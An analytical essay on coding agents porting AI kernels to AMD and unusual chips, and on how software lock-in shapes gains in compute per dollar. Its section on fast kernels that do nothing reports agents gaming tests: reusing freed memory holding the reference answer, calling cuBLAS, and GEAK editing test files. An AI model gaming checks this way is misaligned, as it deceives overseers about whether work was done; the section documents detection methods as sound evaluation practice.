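In November, Anthropic said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, got prompt processing for one model working on AMD's MI355X in about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*). Such work had previously taken up to 12 months. The agent wrote almost all of the kernels by itself.

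The three-day figure covers only prompt processing, the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's text. It doesn't cover the next stage, in which the model writes its answer and depends much more on memory speed. It also doesn't cover other models or training. "Up to 12 months" is the top of a range, so the typical saving may be smaller than the 120-fold reduction the two figures imply.

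Much of what the figure leaves out is training. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most of the rest to research and development. Moving only inference to AMD's chips would still shift up to $3 billion of work every six months, which is more than enough to justify a port.

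Agents can write training kernels too, as KernelEvolve did for MTIA and Meta's agents did for AMD's MI350X. But large training runs are harder to test. An agent can check a kernel in seconds, while a small numerical error might not visibly harm a model until it has trained for weeks on thousands of chips.

Both companies gain from these stories. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers and is preparing to list its shares, and AMD wants customers to believe that leaving Nvidia is easy. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) counts AMD's investment in Anthropic among the industry's circular financing arrangements. Still, Anthropic probably would not have placed its large order with AMD if the port had failed. Agents will have to redo much of the work for the MI455X chips in that order, because they use different instructions.

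SemiAnalysis offers more independent evidence. Shan and colleagues use agents to get newly released models running on AMD's and Nvidia's chips for the InferenceX benchmark. An agent finds the instructions for a model, starts the tests and, if the serving program crashes, looks for the bug in that program's code. Developers of open-source programs such as vLLM have accepted several of the resulting fixes. Shan and colleagues say that their team of two or three engineers couldn't have worked this quickly three to six months earlier.

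### Results on less common chips

Zang and colleagues also tested whether agents' skills carry over from Nvidia's chips to others. Each agent had to write Triton kernels for the same 110 PyTorch operations on six kinds of chip, with 30 minutes for each operation. Three of the chips come from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two are anonymous. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test. The table compares Claude Code with AutoKernel, a specialized kernel-writing agent that used the Chinese model GLM-5.0 in this test.

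| Chip | AutoKernel, correct | Claude Code with Opus 4.6, correct | Speed of Claude Code's kernels against PyTorch's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 87% | 92% | 0.86 times |
| Moore Threads | 56% | 93% | 0.80 times |
| Hygon | 64% | 88% | 0.87 times |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 25% | 83% | 0.83 times |
| Anonymous chip A | 53% | 89% | 0.18 times |
| Anonymous chip B | 59% | 96% | 0.89 times |

AutoKernel's accuracy fell from 87% on Nvidia to 25% on Iluvatar CoreX, while Claude Code's fell only from 92% to 83%. A better model can therefore make up for much of a chip's unfamiliarity. But on anonymous chip A, Claude Code's correct kernels ran less than a fifth as fast as the existing ones. Most other agents' kernels were also slow on it, so the chip's Triton compiler may be part of the cause.

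Some of the failures came from the chips' software. On Iluvatar CoreX, the compiler sometimes crashed or stopped responding, and at least ten of the 110 operations ran into unsupported features or number formats. On Moore Threads' chip, the compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit whole numbers. An agent can work around such faults, but Claude Code needed up to twice as many tokens and twice as much time on the other chips as on Nvidia's.

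Even so, the whole study cost only around $20,000 and used about 15 billion tokens. At that average price per token, a correct kernel for the Nvidia chip cost between $2 and $8, depending on the agent, although the strongest models cost more than the average.

Correct kernels weren't always useful. Claude Code succeeded on 94% of the operations from Nvidia's cuBLAS library, but its versions ran at about half the library's speed. It succeeded on only 68% of the operations from vLLM, which include the specialized attention kernels companies need to serve language models.

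Triton hides many of the differences between chips. *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test by asking agents to write kernels in the chips' own low-level instructions. It covers three accelerators with few public examples: PLENA, a research design tested in simulation; AMD's NPU, a small AI processor; and Google's open Coral NPU design. The agents received the manuals and code-checking tools, and had 15 to 25 rounds to get each kernel right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best.

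| Kernels GPT-5.2 completed | PLENA | AMD NPU | Coral NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, such as softmax | 37 of 50 | 16 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Combinations, such as attention | 19 of 40 | 3 of 35 | 1 of 10 |
| Whole blocks of a model | 0 of 10 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 |
| All tasks | 56% | 17% | 47% |

No model completed a full transformer block on any of the accelerators. The difference between PLENA and AMD's NPU may be partly due to documentation, since the agents received almost three times as much text about PLENA.

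All four models in the test date from 2025, and the newer ones did far better. On PLENA, DeepSeek's R1 from January completed 1% of the tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 from May completed 12%, and GPT-5.2 from December completed 56%. Companies also allow more attempts than Nie and colleagues did. KernelEvolve, for example, tries hundreds of candidates for one kernel. The scores therefore probably understate what agents could do on a new chip today. Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview are more recent, but they were on AMD's GPU, a much more familiar target than a new chip.

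Coding agents also do much better when they can learn from examples or earlier attempts on a particular chip. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan et al., 2026) reviews work on Huawei's Ascend chips, for which there is far less public code than for Nvidia's GPUs. EvoKernel, a system that stores what it learns from earlier attempts, raised leading models' success rate on Ascend kernels from 11% to 83%. Another project trained a model on Ascend examples and on results from the chip itself, which raised the share of moderately difficult kernels that compiled within ten attempts from zero to 95.5%.

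### Fast kernels that do nothing

An agent rewarded for fast kernels may find a way to pass the tests without doing the calculation. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch operations, but other programmers soon found that some were slow or didn't work. Sereda, Bartan and colleagues note in *KForge* (2026) that the system had exploited weaknesses in the program that tested it.

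Gao and colleagues describe how such a trick can work in KernelBench. The test program calculates the right answer with PyTorch and stores it in the GPU's memory. If the program releases that memory, the new kernel may receive the same space for its output. A kernel that does nothing then leaves the right answer in place, passes the correctness test and appears extremely fast. Other kernels call Nvidia's cuBLAS library to do the work that the agent was supposed to program.

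Zang and colleagues caught some of these tricks by running each program twice, the second time with an empty kernel in place of the agent's. If the output stayed the same, the agent's kernel couldn't have produced it. This test, a scan for forbidden commands and other checks together caught 43 cheating submissions from models working without feedback. One further check looked for traces of the kernel in the chip's records, but it worked only on Nvidia's hardware because the other chips lacked suitable profilers. Buyers of less common chips therefore have fewer ways to check an agent's work.

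AMD had similar problems with GEAK, its own kernel-writing agent. Shan and colleagues report that AMD had to stop GEAK from changing the test files, and that a related tool looks for code that simply prints "PASS". At one point GEAK's scoring program was timing the original kernel instead of the agent's new one.

Accurately measured speedups can also mislead if the original kernel is poorly optimized. In AMD's benchmark, GEAK made 20 kernels written in HIP an average of nine times faster, and Claude Code made them six times faster. On four tasks from rocPRIM, a library that AMD's engineers maintain, GEAK's speedup was only 1.2-fold. Kernels also account for only part of a model's running time. Sereda and colleagues' agent rewrote three kernels in Nvidia's software for serving language models and sped up one of them by as much as 43%, but the whole model ran only 2% faster.

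AMD now uses a program called Hyperloom to guard against this. It finds the slowest kernels in a working model, sends them to GEAK and keeps a new version only if the whole model runs faster. One rewritten kernel sped up a model on the MI355X by about 22%. NAND Research reports that Hyperloom raised a model's output by 38% in an internal AMD demonstration.

### Chips for the agents to test on

AMD's shortage of GPUs for its own developers shows how much test hardware agents can use. An AMD engineer working on software that spreads a model over several machines used to need a couple of eight-GPU machines. An engineer may now run dozens of agents, each of which can start more. If 100 engineers each ran 24 agents and every agent needed one eight-GPU machine, they would use 19,200 GPUs. In July 2026 AMD planned to add about 8,000 GPUs for its developers by the end of the year.

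Shan and colleagues consider this one of the two main risks to AMD's progress. AMD's managers had just moved machines away from the engineers who test vLLM, which set back their work. AMD also can't sell the GPUs it keeps for its own developers.

The shortage would be worse for a start-up with only a few prototypes. Its agents could use a simulator, as Nie and colleagues' agents did for PLENA and Coral, but detailed simulation is much slower than a real chip. A simulator also can't reveal faults that its designers didn't anticipate, such as unreliable links between machines. Agents therefore shift some of the cost of a new platform from engineers' salaries to test hardware.

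### Will agents tie developers to CUDA in a new way?

Some observers think agents have already ended CUDA's advantage. According to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, the analyst Austin Lyons declared after Brown's talk that the era of the CUDA moat was over. The contrary argument is that language models learn from public code, far more of which is for CUDA than for any rival. If agents work best on Nvidia's chips, developers who rely on them have a new reason to stay with Nvidia.

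There is some evidence for this new tie. AutoKernel did worse on every other chip in Zang and colleagues' test, and KernelCraft's agents struggled with instruction sets they had rarely or never encountered. Chip makers are also trying to improve models' knowledge of their products. AMD has written guides to ROCm for coding agents, and Su said that AMD would benefit if the leading models had good knowledge of its designs. AMD (2026) also says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helps write GPU code for AMD chips.

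But a chip maker can weaken this tie much more easily than the old one. Nvidia took well over a decade to build a community of CUDA programmers, while KernelEvolve could program MTIA using Meta's private manuals. Public CUDA code can even help Nvidia's rivals, since Sereda and colleagues' system can give an agent a working CUDA kernel as a guide to writing the same operation for Apple's chips. Meta already has more kernels in Triton, which also runs on AMD's GPUs and MTIA, than in CUDA.

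Open code gives AMD another advantage. Shan and colleagues point out that agents can read AMD's compiler and most of its kernels, so they can trace a fault to its cause. Nvidia supplies some of its best kernels only in compiled form. Sereda and colleagues worked only on kernels whose source code they could read.

Agents may also improve a rival's software more than Nvidia's, because Nvidia's is closer to its limit. Sereda and colleagues gained 2% on Nvidia's B200, while the average speedup on Intel's Arc B580, a gaming card, was fivefold. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the B200 figure is for a whole model running on highly tuned software and the Intel figure is for 37 small tasks compared with ordinary PyTorch. Nvidia's users can also have a lot of room for improvement, as Meta's 60% gain shows.

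The device from the earlier examples is three times as good as a GPU on paper, but 1.2 times as good with software that delivers 40% of that advantage. If agents raised that share to 80%, the device would be 2.4 times as good. If they also made GPU programs 60% faster, its advantage would fall to 1.5 times.

Agents also reduce the switching cost. Without them, the small buyer would have to spend $20 million to save $3.3 million over two years. If agents cut the whole cost tenfold, to $2 million, the company would gain by switching even if nobody else did. But if only half of the $20 million is for writing kernels, and the rest is for testing, training staff and delays that agents don't shorten, the cost would fall only to $11 million. Switching would then pay only if agents also raised the delivered share to about 80%, which would increase the saving to $11.7 million.

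For chips that resemble GPUs, agents are therefore likely to weaken lock-in more than they strengthen it. A new kind of chip needs thorough manuals, a compiler that rarely crashes, good profilers and enough hardware for testing before agents can help much. Those are expensive, but a start-up can produce them before it has any customers, whereas it can't recruit a large community of programmers until many people own its chip.

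## How much of today's software a new kind of device could use

Engineers and coding agents can port a kernel because the original shows them what the new version should calculate, and they can check that the results match. Some proposed devices are so different from GPUs that there is no existing program to reproduce, so their makers need new models or even new algorithms. The table orders the main candidates by how much of today's software they could use.

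| Device | What developers can keep | What they must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Digital chip with an unusual layout, such as the Cerebras wafer | Trained models and most PyTorch code | Kernels and the software that serves many users at once |
| Chip with one model built in, such as Taalas's HC1 | One trained model, at lower precision | The chip itself, for each new model |
| Photonic or analog matrix device | The architecture and most trained weights | The compiler, calibration and part of the training |
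| Neuromorphic chip, such as Intel's Loihi 2 | Training data and some converted weights | Training methods and often the architecture |
| Thermodynamic device that draws random samples | Training data and the digital parts of a program | The model and its basic algorithm |

So far, large customers have bought only devices near the top of this list. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake names GPUs, TPUs, Trainium, Cerebras and Groq as the designs that have seen real deployment. All are digital chips that run ordinary neural networks.

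### Speeding up one part of a program

Many new devices speed up only one kind of operation, usually matrix multiplication. Amdahl's law gives the effect on a whole program. If an operation takes a share $f$ of the running time and the device does it $s$ times faster, the program speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 80 of them multiplying matrices. A device that multiplies matrices 100 times faster cuts those 80 seconds to 0.8 but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The program now takes 20.8 seconds, so it runs only 4.8 times as fast.

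| Share of time spent on matrix multiplication | Whole program, if multiplication is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 96% | 7.4 times | 20 times | 25 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If this device cost the same to buy and run as a GPU, it would give a twenty- to fiftyfold improvement only for programs that spend 96–99% of their time on matrix multiplication.

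### The Cerebras wafer

The current Cerebras chip has about 900,000 small cores, each with 48 kilobytes of memory and direct links only to its neighbors. Developers can program it through PyTorch or write their own kernels in a C-like language called CSL, according to *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026). A trained transformer can run on it without retraining, but GPU kernels cannot be reused because they are written for a large memory that every core can reach about equally fast. On the Cerebras chip, the most distant memory can take 1,000 times as long to reach as a core's own.

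*WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes rewriting the main operations of a language model for the previous Cerebras chip in about 7,000 lines of CSL. Even swapping a matrix's rows and columns, a routine step on a GPU, meant sending data from one corner of the wafer to the opposite one, so the new code rearranges the calculation to avoid the swap. Two existing systems, one designed for GPUs and the other for Graphcore's chip, ran the models 100 to 400 times slower than the new code.

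With WaferLLM, the wafer multiplied a matrix by a vector 606 times as fast as an Nvidia A100 from the same manufacturing generation, but generated text only 38 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a drop that large would occur if just 2.5% of the GPU's running time went to work that the wafer doesn't speed up. The energy saving also shrank, from 22-fold to 1.7-fold. Energy is a better guide to compute per dollar here than speed, because a whole wafer costs far more than one GPU.

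WaferLLM also couldn't serve many users efficiently. When a chip answers several requests together, it keeps doing useless work for those that finish early until the longest one ends. With eight requests at a time, this wasted around half of the computation or more. A GPU server avoids this by having an ordinary processor hand out new requests, but each exchange between that processor and the wafer takes about 7,000 clock cycles. In *MeshRT*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) moved these decisions onto the wafer. Their compiler adds a few bytes to the data that cores already pass along, recording which requests have finished and which part of the model each token needs next.

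On OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, this raised peak output on four wafers from 5,272 to 172,614 tokens a second. The researchers calculated both figures from measurements of the model's parts. They estimate that 80 Nvidia H200 GPUs, which draw about as much power, would produce at most 123,000. Better software raised the wafers' output from 4% of the GPUs' to 140%, which would take almost nine years at the trend rate of progress. WaferLLM was research software, though, and the code Cerebras uses for paying customers may have been faster to begin with.

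The wafer still has weaknesses that software can't remove. GPUs with the same power could process prompts 9 to 22 times as fast in total, because the wafer's simple cores do less arithmetic. Every core also stores a complete copy of its program, leaving less room for the model, so a model with 9 billion parameters needs two wafers. MeshRT requires every type of operation to be known in advance, so an architecture like Mamba might need new kernels and new ways of handling these decisions.

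### A chip that runs one model

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, makes chips with a model's weights built into the circuits. Its first product, the HC1, runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The company needs almost no kernels or compiler for it, and a customer who sends and receives text doesn't have to know what the chip is.

Designing a new chip for every model would be prohibitively expensive. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that a straightforward hardwired chip for a model with 120 billion parameters would need over 200 sets of photomasks, the stencils that print a chip's layers, costing $6 billion. Taalas changes only two of the chip's metal layers for each model, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). The company says it can go from finished weights to working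 cards in two months.

Taalas's co-founder Bajic claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 is nearly ten times as fast for a single user as the best alternative, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. If customers received all of that cost saving, it would reach the lower end of the range for a ten-year jump. But these are the company's own figures for one small model from 2024, which it compressed to a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers with some loss of quality.

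The saving also lasts only as long as people want that model. If the price of reaching a given benchmark score keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, newer models on ordinary chips would cancel a twentyfold advantage in 16 to 22 months. The chip's owner no longer depends on CUDA but now depends on one set of weights. Customers can still make small adjustments with LoRA, which trains a few extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed, but the chip cannot train a new model.

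AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). In late November it was still unclear how the two would fit together, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026).

### Multiplying with light and electric current

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through the cell. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. Each cell's current equals its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up where they meet in a wire. A column of cells can therefore multiply inputs by weights and add the results without moving the weights.

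Suppose two cells have conductances of 5 and 10 microsiemens and receive 0.2 and 0.3 volts. Their currents are 1 and 3 microamps, so the wire carries the correct total of 4 microamps. If the second cell drifts to 11 microsiemens, the total becomes 4.3, an error of 7.5%. A converter then rounds the result to a digital number, which adds another error. Photonic devices, which multiply by dimming or redirecting light, are also subject to noise and limited precision.

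*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports running a real but small transformer this way. The model was BERT-mini, which has four layers and was trained to sort news articles into four categories. The researchers ran its main matrix operations on a photonic core that handles 16-by-16 matrices, so they had to cut every larger matrix into tiles and process them one after another. A 256-by-256 matrix makes 256 tiles. Accuracy fell from 93.0% on electronic hardware to 90.5%, which means the model made over a third more mistakes. The experiment with training on the device itself was much simpler. The device learned XOR, a logic problem with only four possible inputs.

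Noise does more harm to models that write text. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), Llama 3.1 8B scored 38% on a reasoning test under analog hardware noise. Training LoRA weights to compensate raised the score to 71%, still about 15 percentage points below the digital version. A loss of that size could cancel the benefit of cheaper computation, since a customer might get equally good answers from a smaller digital model.

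Training on analog hardware is also difficult because a memory cell can hold only a limited number of levels, so it can't record an adjustment of a tenth of a level. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a method that adds up such small changes until they are large enough to write. The method also leaves the original weights in place and trains only LoRA weights, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. However, cells vary from chip to chip. If each chip needed its own adaptation, the cost would grow with every chip a company bought, whereas the cost of writing a digital kernel would not.

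Developers might do better with diffusion language models. Ordinary language models are autoregressive: they fix each token before writing the next, so one wrong token can cause errors in the text after it. A diffusion language model starts with a masked text and fills it in over several rounds, which leaves more of the text undecided until the model has more context. In simulations and tests on a cluster of 16 analog chips, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Autoregression*) found that diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as autoregressive models. A laboratory that switched to diffusion models would have to replace its main models as well as its kernels.

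### Loihi and spiking neurons

Neuromorphic chips compute with spikes, brief signals that artificial neurons send to one another. In a simple version, each neuron keeps a running total of its input that shrinks over time. Suppose the total halves at every step, each incoming spike adds 6, and the neuron fires when the total reaches 10. If a spike arrives at each step, the total goes from 6 to 9 and then to 10.5, so the neuron fires at the third step and resets. A neuron that receives no spikes requires almost no computation, so the chip saves energy when few neurons are active.

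Spikes make training difficult. Standard training calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the result, but a slight change usually leaves a spike unchanged and occasionally creates or removes one. Researchers therefore replace the spike with a smooth curve during training, or train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one afterwards.

Intel introduced its first Loihi chip in 2018. It released Loihi 2 in 2021 with Lava, an open-source framework in which programs consist of separate processes that exchange spikes. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), the first chip had one kind of neuron and all-or-nothing spikes, while Loihi 2 lets developers program the neurons and send spikes of different sizes, which brings the chip closer to ordinary neural networks.

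Even basic operations can need a new design. *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (2025) is entirely about how to add numbers on Loihi 2. Loihi is fully digital, so its mismatch with current software comes from how it organizes computation rather than from noise.

Researchers have also adapted language models to the chip. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) explains that each weight must fit into 8 bits and that the hardware works best when each neuron needs only its own data. Attention is a poor match because it compares every token with many others. The chip's capacity is also limited. Intel's largest system has 128 billion connections across 1,152 chips, or about 111 million per chip. At one connection per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B would need about 72 Loihi 2 chips, while Taalas fits the model on one of its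 own chips.

Neuromorphic chips have done well on small tasks with continuous signals. In one comparison, a program for removing background noise from speech used 74 times less power on Loihi 2 than a different program used on a small Nvidia computer. That could matter a great deal for hearing aids, but it is weak evidence about the cost of running a large language model.

### Hardware that draws random samples

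Thermodynamic and probabilistic devices use random physical fluctuations to do calculations. Their designers choose how the parts influence one another, let the system settle and then read its state. A state $x$ with energy $E(x)$ appears with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-E(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Take two random bits with an energy of 0 when they match and 2 when they differ, at a temperature of 1. Each differing state is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, times as likely as each matching one, so the bits match about 88% of the time. A digital chip has to calculate such probabilities and generate random numbers, while this device produces samples just by fluctuating.

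*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype built at the start-up Normal Computing from eight coupled circuits on a circuit board. The prototype was used to draw samples and to invert a matrix. The matrix describes the couplings between the circuits, and the way their voltages vary together, averaged over many readings, gives its inverse. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many readings.

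Extropic, an American start-up, is developing chips made of many random bits. In October 2025 it estimated that these chips could match GPUs on a simple image-generation benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate came from an analysis of a proposed device and a model designed for it.

A device for fast random sampling would barely help today's language models. To generate one token, Llama 3.1 8B does about 16 billion arithmetic operations and then draws a single random sample from its vocabulary. If that draw took 0.1% of the running time, making it instant would speed up the model by about 0.1%. The device would be useful only for an algorithm whose running time is mostly sampling.

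### Where porting skill stops helping

Engineers porting software to the Cerebras wafer have a precise target, because the new kernel must give nearly the same answer as the old one. Agents can work toward such a target even on unfamiliar instruction sets, although the ones Nie and colleagues tested couldn't complete a whole transformer block. Agents that can port software could also help with photonic and analog devices by writing the code that divides matrices into tiles, measuring each chip's errors and running the training that compensates for them. The target for these devices is less exact, because someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, but engineers can still compare the results with the digital model's.

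A spiking or sampling device often has no such standard. An agent could translate a transformer into spikes or random bits and get correct answers, but the result might run more slowly than the original does on a GPU. The task is therefore to find a different model that works as well and suits the device, and nobody knows whether one exists. Agents capable of machine-learning research could speed up the search, but they would have to train and compare many models, which costs far more than testing a kernel and is much less certain to succeed.

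For a wafer or an analog chip, better porting can raise $u$, the share of a device's paper advantage that it delivers in practice. If a device has no competitive algorithm for the work that AI companies need, $u$ is close to zero for that work, and a larger paper advantage hardly helps.

### Would new algorithms follow the hardware?

Developers of these devices argue that suitable algorithms don't exist yet because researchers haven't had the hardware to run them. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) makes this case for diffusion models, which generate an image or text by repeatedly running a neural network and then taking a random step. The method doesn't fix how much of the work each part does. Researchers have given most of it to the network and kept the random step simple, which suits GPUs. With a device that draws random samples very quickly, they could make each random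 step do more. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* adds that diffusion models need randomness, so a device's natural noise could supply it instead of causing errors.

The history of GPUs gives this argument some support, since large neural networks became popular only after researchers had chips that could train them. Sceptics can reply that neural networks could read handwritten digits long before anyone ran them on a gaming card, so the first people to do so knew what to speed up and could measure the gain immediately. A thermodynamic chip has neither a proven algorithm of comparable importance nor a market like gaming to pay for its development, and it must compete with GPUs and models designed for them that keep improving.

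Researchers could settle part of this dispute before anyone builds a large device by simulating sampling-based models on GPUs and comparing them with transformers. They could test other neglected architectures the same way. Developers can fairly object that simulation is slow and that some advantages may appear only at scales too large to simulate.

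## Whether lock-in smooths a jump in compute per dollar or postpones it

Suppose engineers have proved that a new device is ten times as good as a GPU and can run useful models. AI developers still won't get ten times as much compute for their money straight away. The argument that they will get it gradually has five steps:

1. Software at first delivers only part of the device's advantage, because programmers have spent years tuning their code for GPUs.
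2. Large buyers with few kernels to port switch early, while most others wait for better software.
3. Factories need time to build up production.
4. The seller charges what buyers will pay, so early customers receive only part of the gain.
5. The new devices join a large stock of older chips that stay in use.

Lock-in explains why the software is immature and buyers are hesitant. But limited production, high prices and the stock of older chips would slow the adoption of even a device that ran CUDA programs perfectly.

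### Four years of adoption

If buyers spend a share $s$ of their money on the new device, and it delivers $m$ times as much compute per dollar as the GPUs on sale that year, the average for all new purchases is

$$(1 - s) + s \times m$$

times the GPUs' level. In the table, the device's share and its delivered advantage both grow as its software improves. The last column converts each year's gain over GPUs into years of progress at Epoch AI's trend rate of 49% a year.

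| Year | Share of spending ($s$) | Delivered advantage ($m$) | Average for all purchases | Extra years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 50% | 8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 80% | 10 | 8.2 | 1.5 |

By the fourth year, buyers are 5.3 years ahead of the trend. If they had all switched at once and received the full tenfold advantage, they would have gained 5.8 years. Slow adoption therefore spreads the gain out but removes little of it. Even with slow adoption, a dollar would buy 3.7 times as much compute in the third year as in the second, including the 49% annual improvement in GPUs.

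The same adoption curve could obscure a much larger jump. A ten-year discontinuity requires a 54-fold advantage. If the device delivered advantages of 16, 27, 43 and 54 times over the four years, the average advantage would be 1.8, 6.2, 22 and 43 times. Buyers would end up nine and a half years ahead of the trend, but no single year would add more than 3.2 years to that lead. Yearly averages would show several years of very fast growth but no ten-year jump.

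The table's shares are assumptions, but sales figures give some idea of how fast buyers move when they have little to port. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's Blackwell systems accounted for 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, their first quarter on sale, and 79% a year later. They offered about twice the performance per dollar of the H100 and ran the same CUDA programs. The device in the table takes four years to reach a similar share, despite a much larger advantage.

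Google's TPU v6e went on sale at about the same time. It had the best performance per dollar of any chip that Epoch AI lists separately, but its share of spending never exceeded 7%. In the last quarter of 2025 its share was 3%, which raised the average performance per dollar of all purchases by about 4%. Lock-in explains only some of the difference, because Google made these chips mainly for itself and Epoch AI values them at what Google paid for them.

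Lock-in can smooth the industry's average progress in compute per dollar while one company still gets a sudden advantage over its rivals. At the late-2025 rate, 5% of a year's spending on AI chips is about $12 billion, which a single large developer could spend. That developer's compute per dollar would triple in the first year, while the industry average would rise by 10%.

### Older chips and the seller's profit

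Older chips delay the gain less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. New purchases of compute are now growing 2.5-fold a year. If they kept growing at that rate apart from the new device's effect, and nobody retired any chips, the device in the table would make the world's stock of compute 6.2 times what it would otherwise have been by the fourth year. New purchases alone would be 8.2 times as large. If buyers stopped increasing their spending, the stock would be 4.6 times as large.

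The seller's prices could matter more. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, or 56 cents per dollar of revenue. The seller of a device with a tenfold advantage could charge enough to leave customers with only a threefold advantage. At an 80% share of spending, the average would then be 2.6 instead of 8.2, putting buyers 2.4 years ahead of the trend instead of 5.3. They would get the rest of the gain only when competition or higher production pushed the price down.

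Shortages would strengthen the seller's position. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has modeled how fast advanced AI might arrive, notes in *Takeoff speeds report* that heavy demand for AI chips could push compute prices back up, depending on how quickly production grows. But lock-in weakens the seller's position, because a buyer who has to pay for porting will switch only if the device's price is low enough for the savings to cover that cost. A company that makes the device for its own use, as Google did with the first TPU, gets the whole gain immediately.

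### Could delay make the eventual jump larger?

The opposite argument is that lock-in holds back a jump and makes it bigger. If the unused device improves by a fraction $d$ each year and GPUs improve by $g$, then $t$ years of delay multiply the device's advantage by

$$\left(\frac{1 + d}{1 + g}\right)^t$$

If the device improves by 60% a year and GPUs by 35%, a five-year delay multiplies the device's advantage by 2.3, so a device that starts out 10 times as good as a GPU ends up 23 times as good. The result depends heavily on both rates.

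| Unused device's yearly improvement | Effect of five years' delay if GPUs improve 35% a year | If GPUs improve 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.55 times | 0.34 times |
| 35% | No change | 0.61 times |
| 60% | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |

At Epoch AI's current trend of 49% a year, even the rapidly improving device gains only a factor of 1.4, or less than a year of progress. If the device instead improves by 20% a year, its tenfold advantage shrinks to 3.4-fold.

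A device without customers rarely improves by 60% a year for long. Chip companies use revenue from one generation to pay for the next, and they learn about faults from customers who run chips at full load. Alpha started with a large lead over Intel's processors and lost most of it within seven years because Intel sold far more chips.

GPUs are the best counterexample. Their measured advantage over CPUs with tuned software rose from 1.5 times in 2005 to 3.9 times in 2010, while few AI researchers were buying them. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but gamers clearly paid for most of the improvement. A photonic chip might similarly benefit from lasers and other parts that telecommunications companies pay to improve, though it needs more than those parts.

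Delay also does little to improve the device's software. If $k$, the device's advantage on paper, grows 2.3-fold while nobody writes kernels, the first customers still get only a small share of that advantage. They would see the larger jump only after programmers had written the software that lock-in delayed.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' survey of abrupt progress covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of them, and at least a hundred years in 15. Many of these jumps depend on how one draws the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that the researchers considered a clear break from the past. They chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in trends generally.

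The kind of measure made a large difference. Jumps of ten years or more appeared in 13 of 16 trends in a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, in four of eight trends in basic physical properties, such as the intensity of artificial light, and in two of six measures of product performance. Only one of the other eight trends, which included measures of overall value and of effects on society, contained such a jump. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar, though the evidence is weak. A chip's peak speed is a single feature, while delivered compute per dollar is much closer to overall value. If the pattern holds for chips, sudden jumps should be more common in listed peak speed than in the compute customers receive per dollar.

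When telecommunications companies moved from copper cables to optical fiber, the physical medium changed as much as it would in a move from electronic to photonic chips. Yet AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the capacity of transatlantic cables, or in a broader measure that combines capacity with distance. Penicillin didn't cause a ten-year jump in the decline of US deaths from syphilis either. Both cases show that the figures people care about can change smoothly even when a much better technology arrives, though neither proves that slow adoption was the reason.

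A new technology can also raise the rate of progress, with or without a large initial step. In 1987 a new superconducting material worked at temperatures that the earlier trend would not have reached for another 140 years. From then on, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. If a new kind of chip improved faster than GPUs after its first sales, that faster improvement could eventually matter more than its initial advantage.

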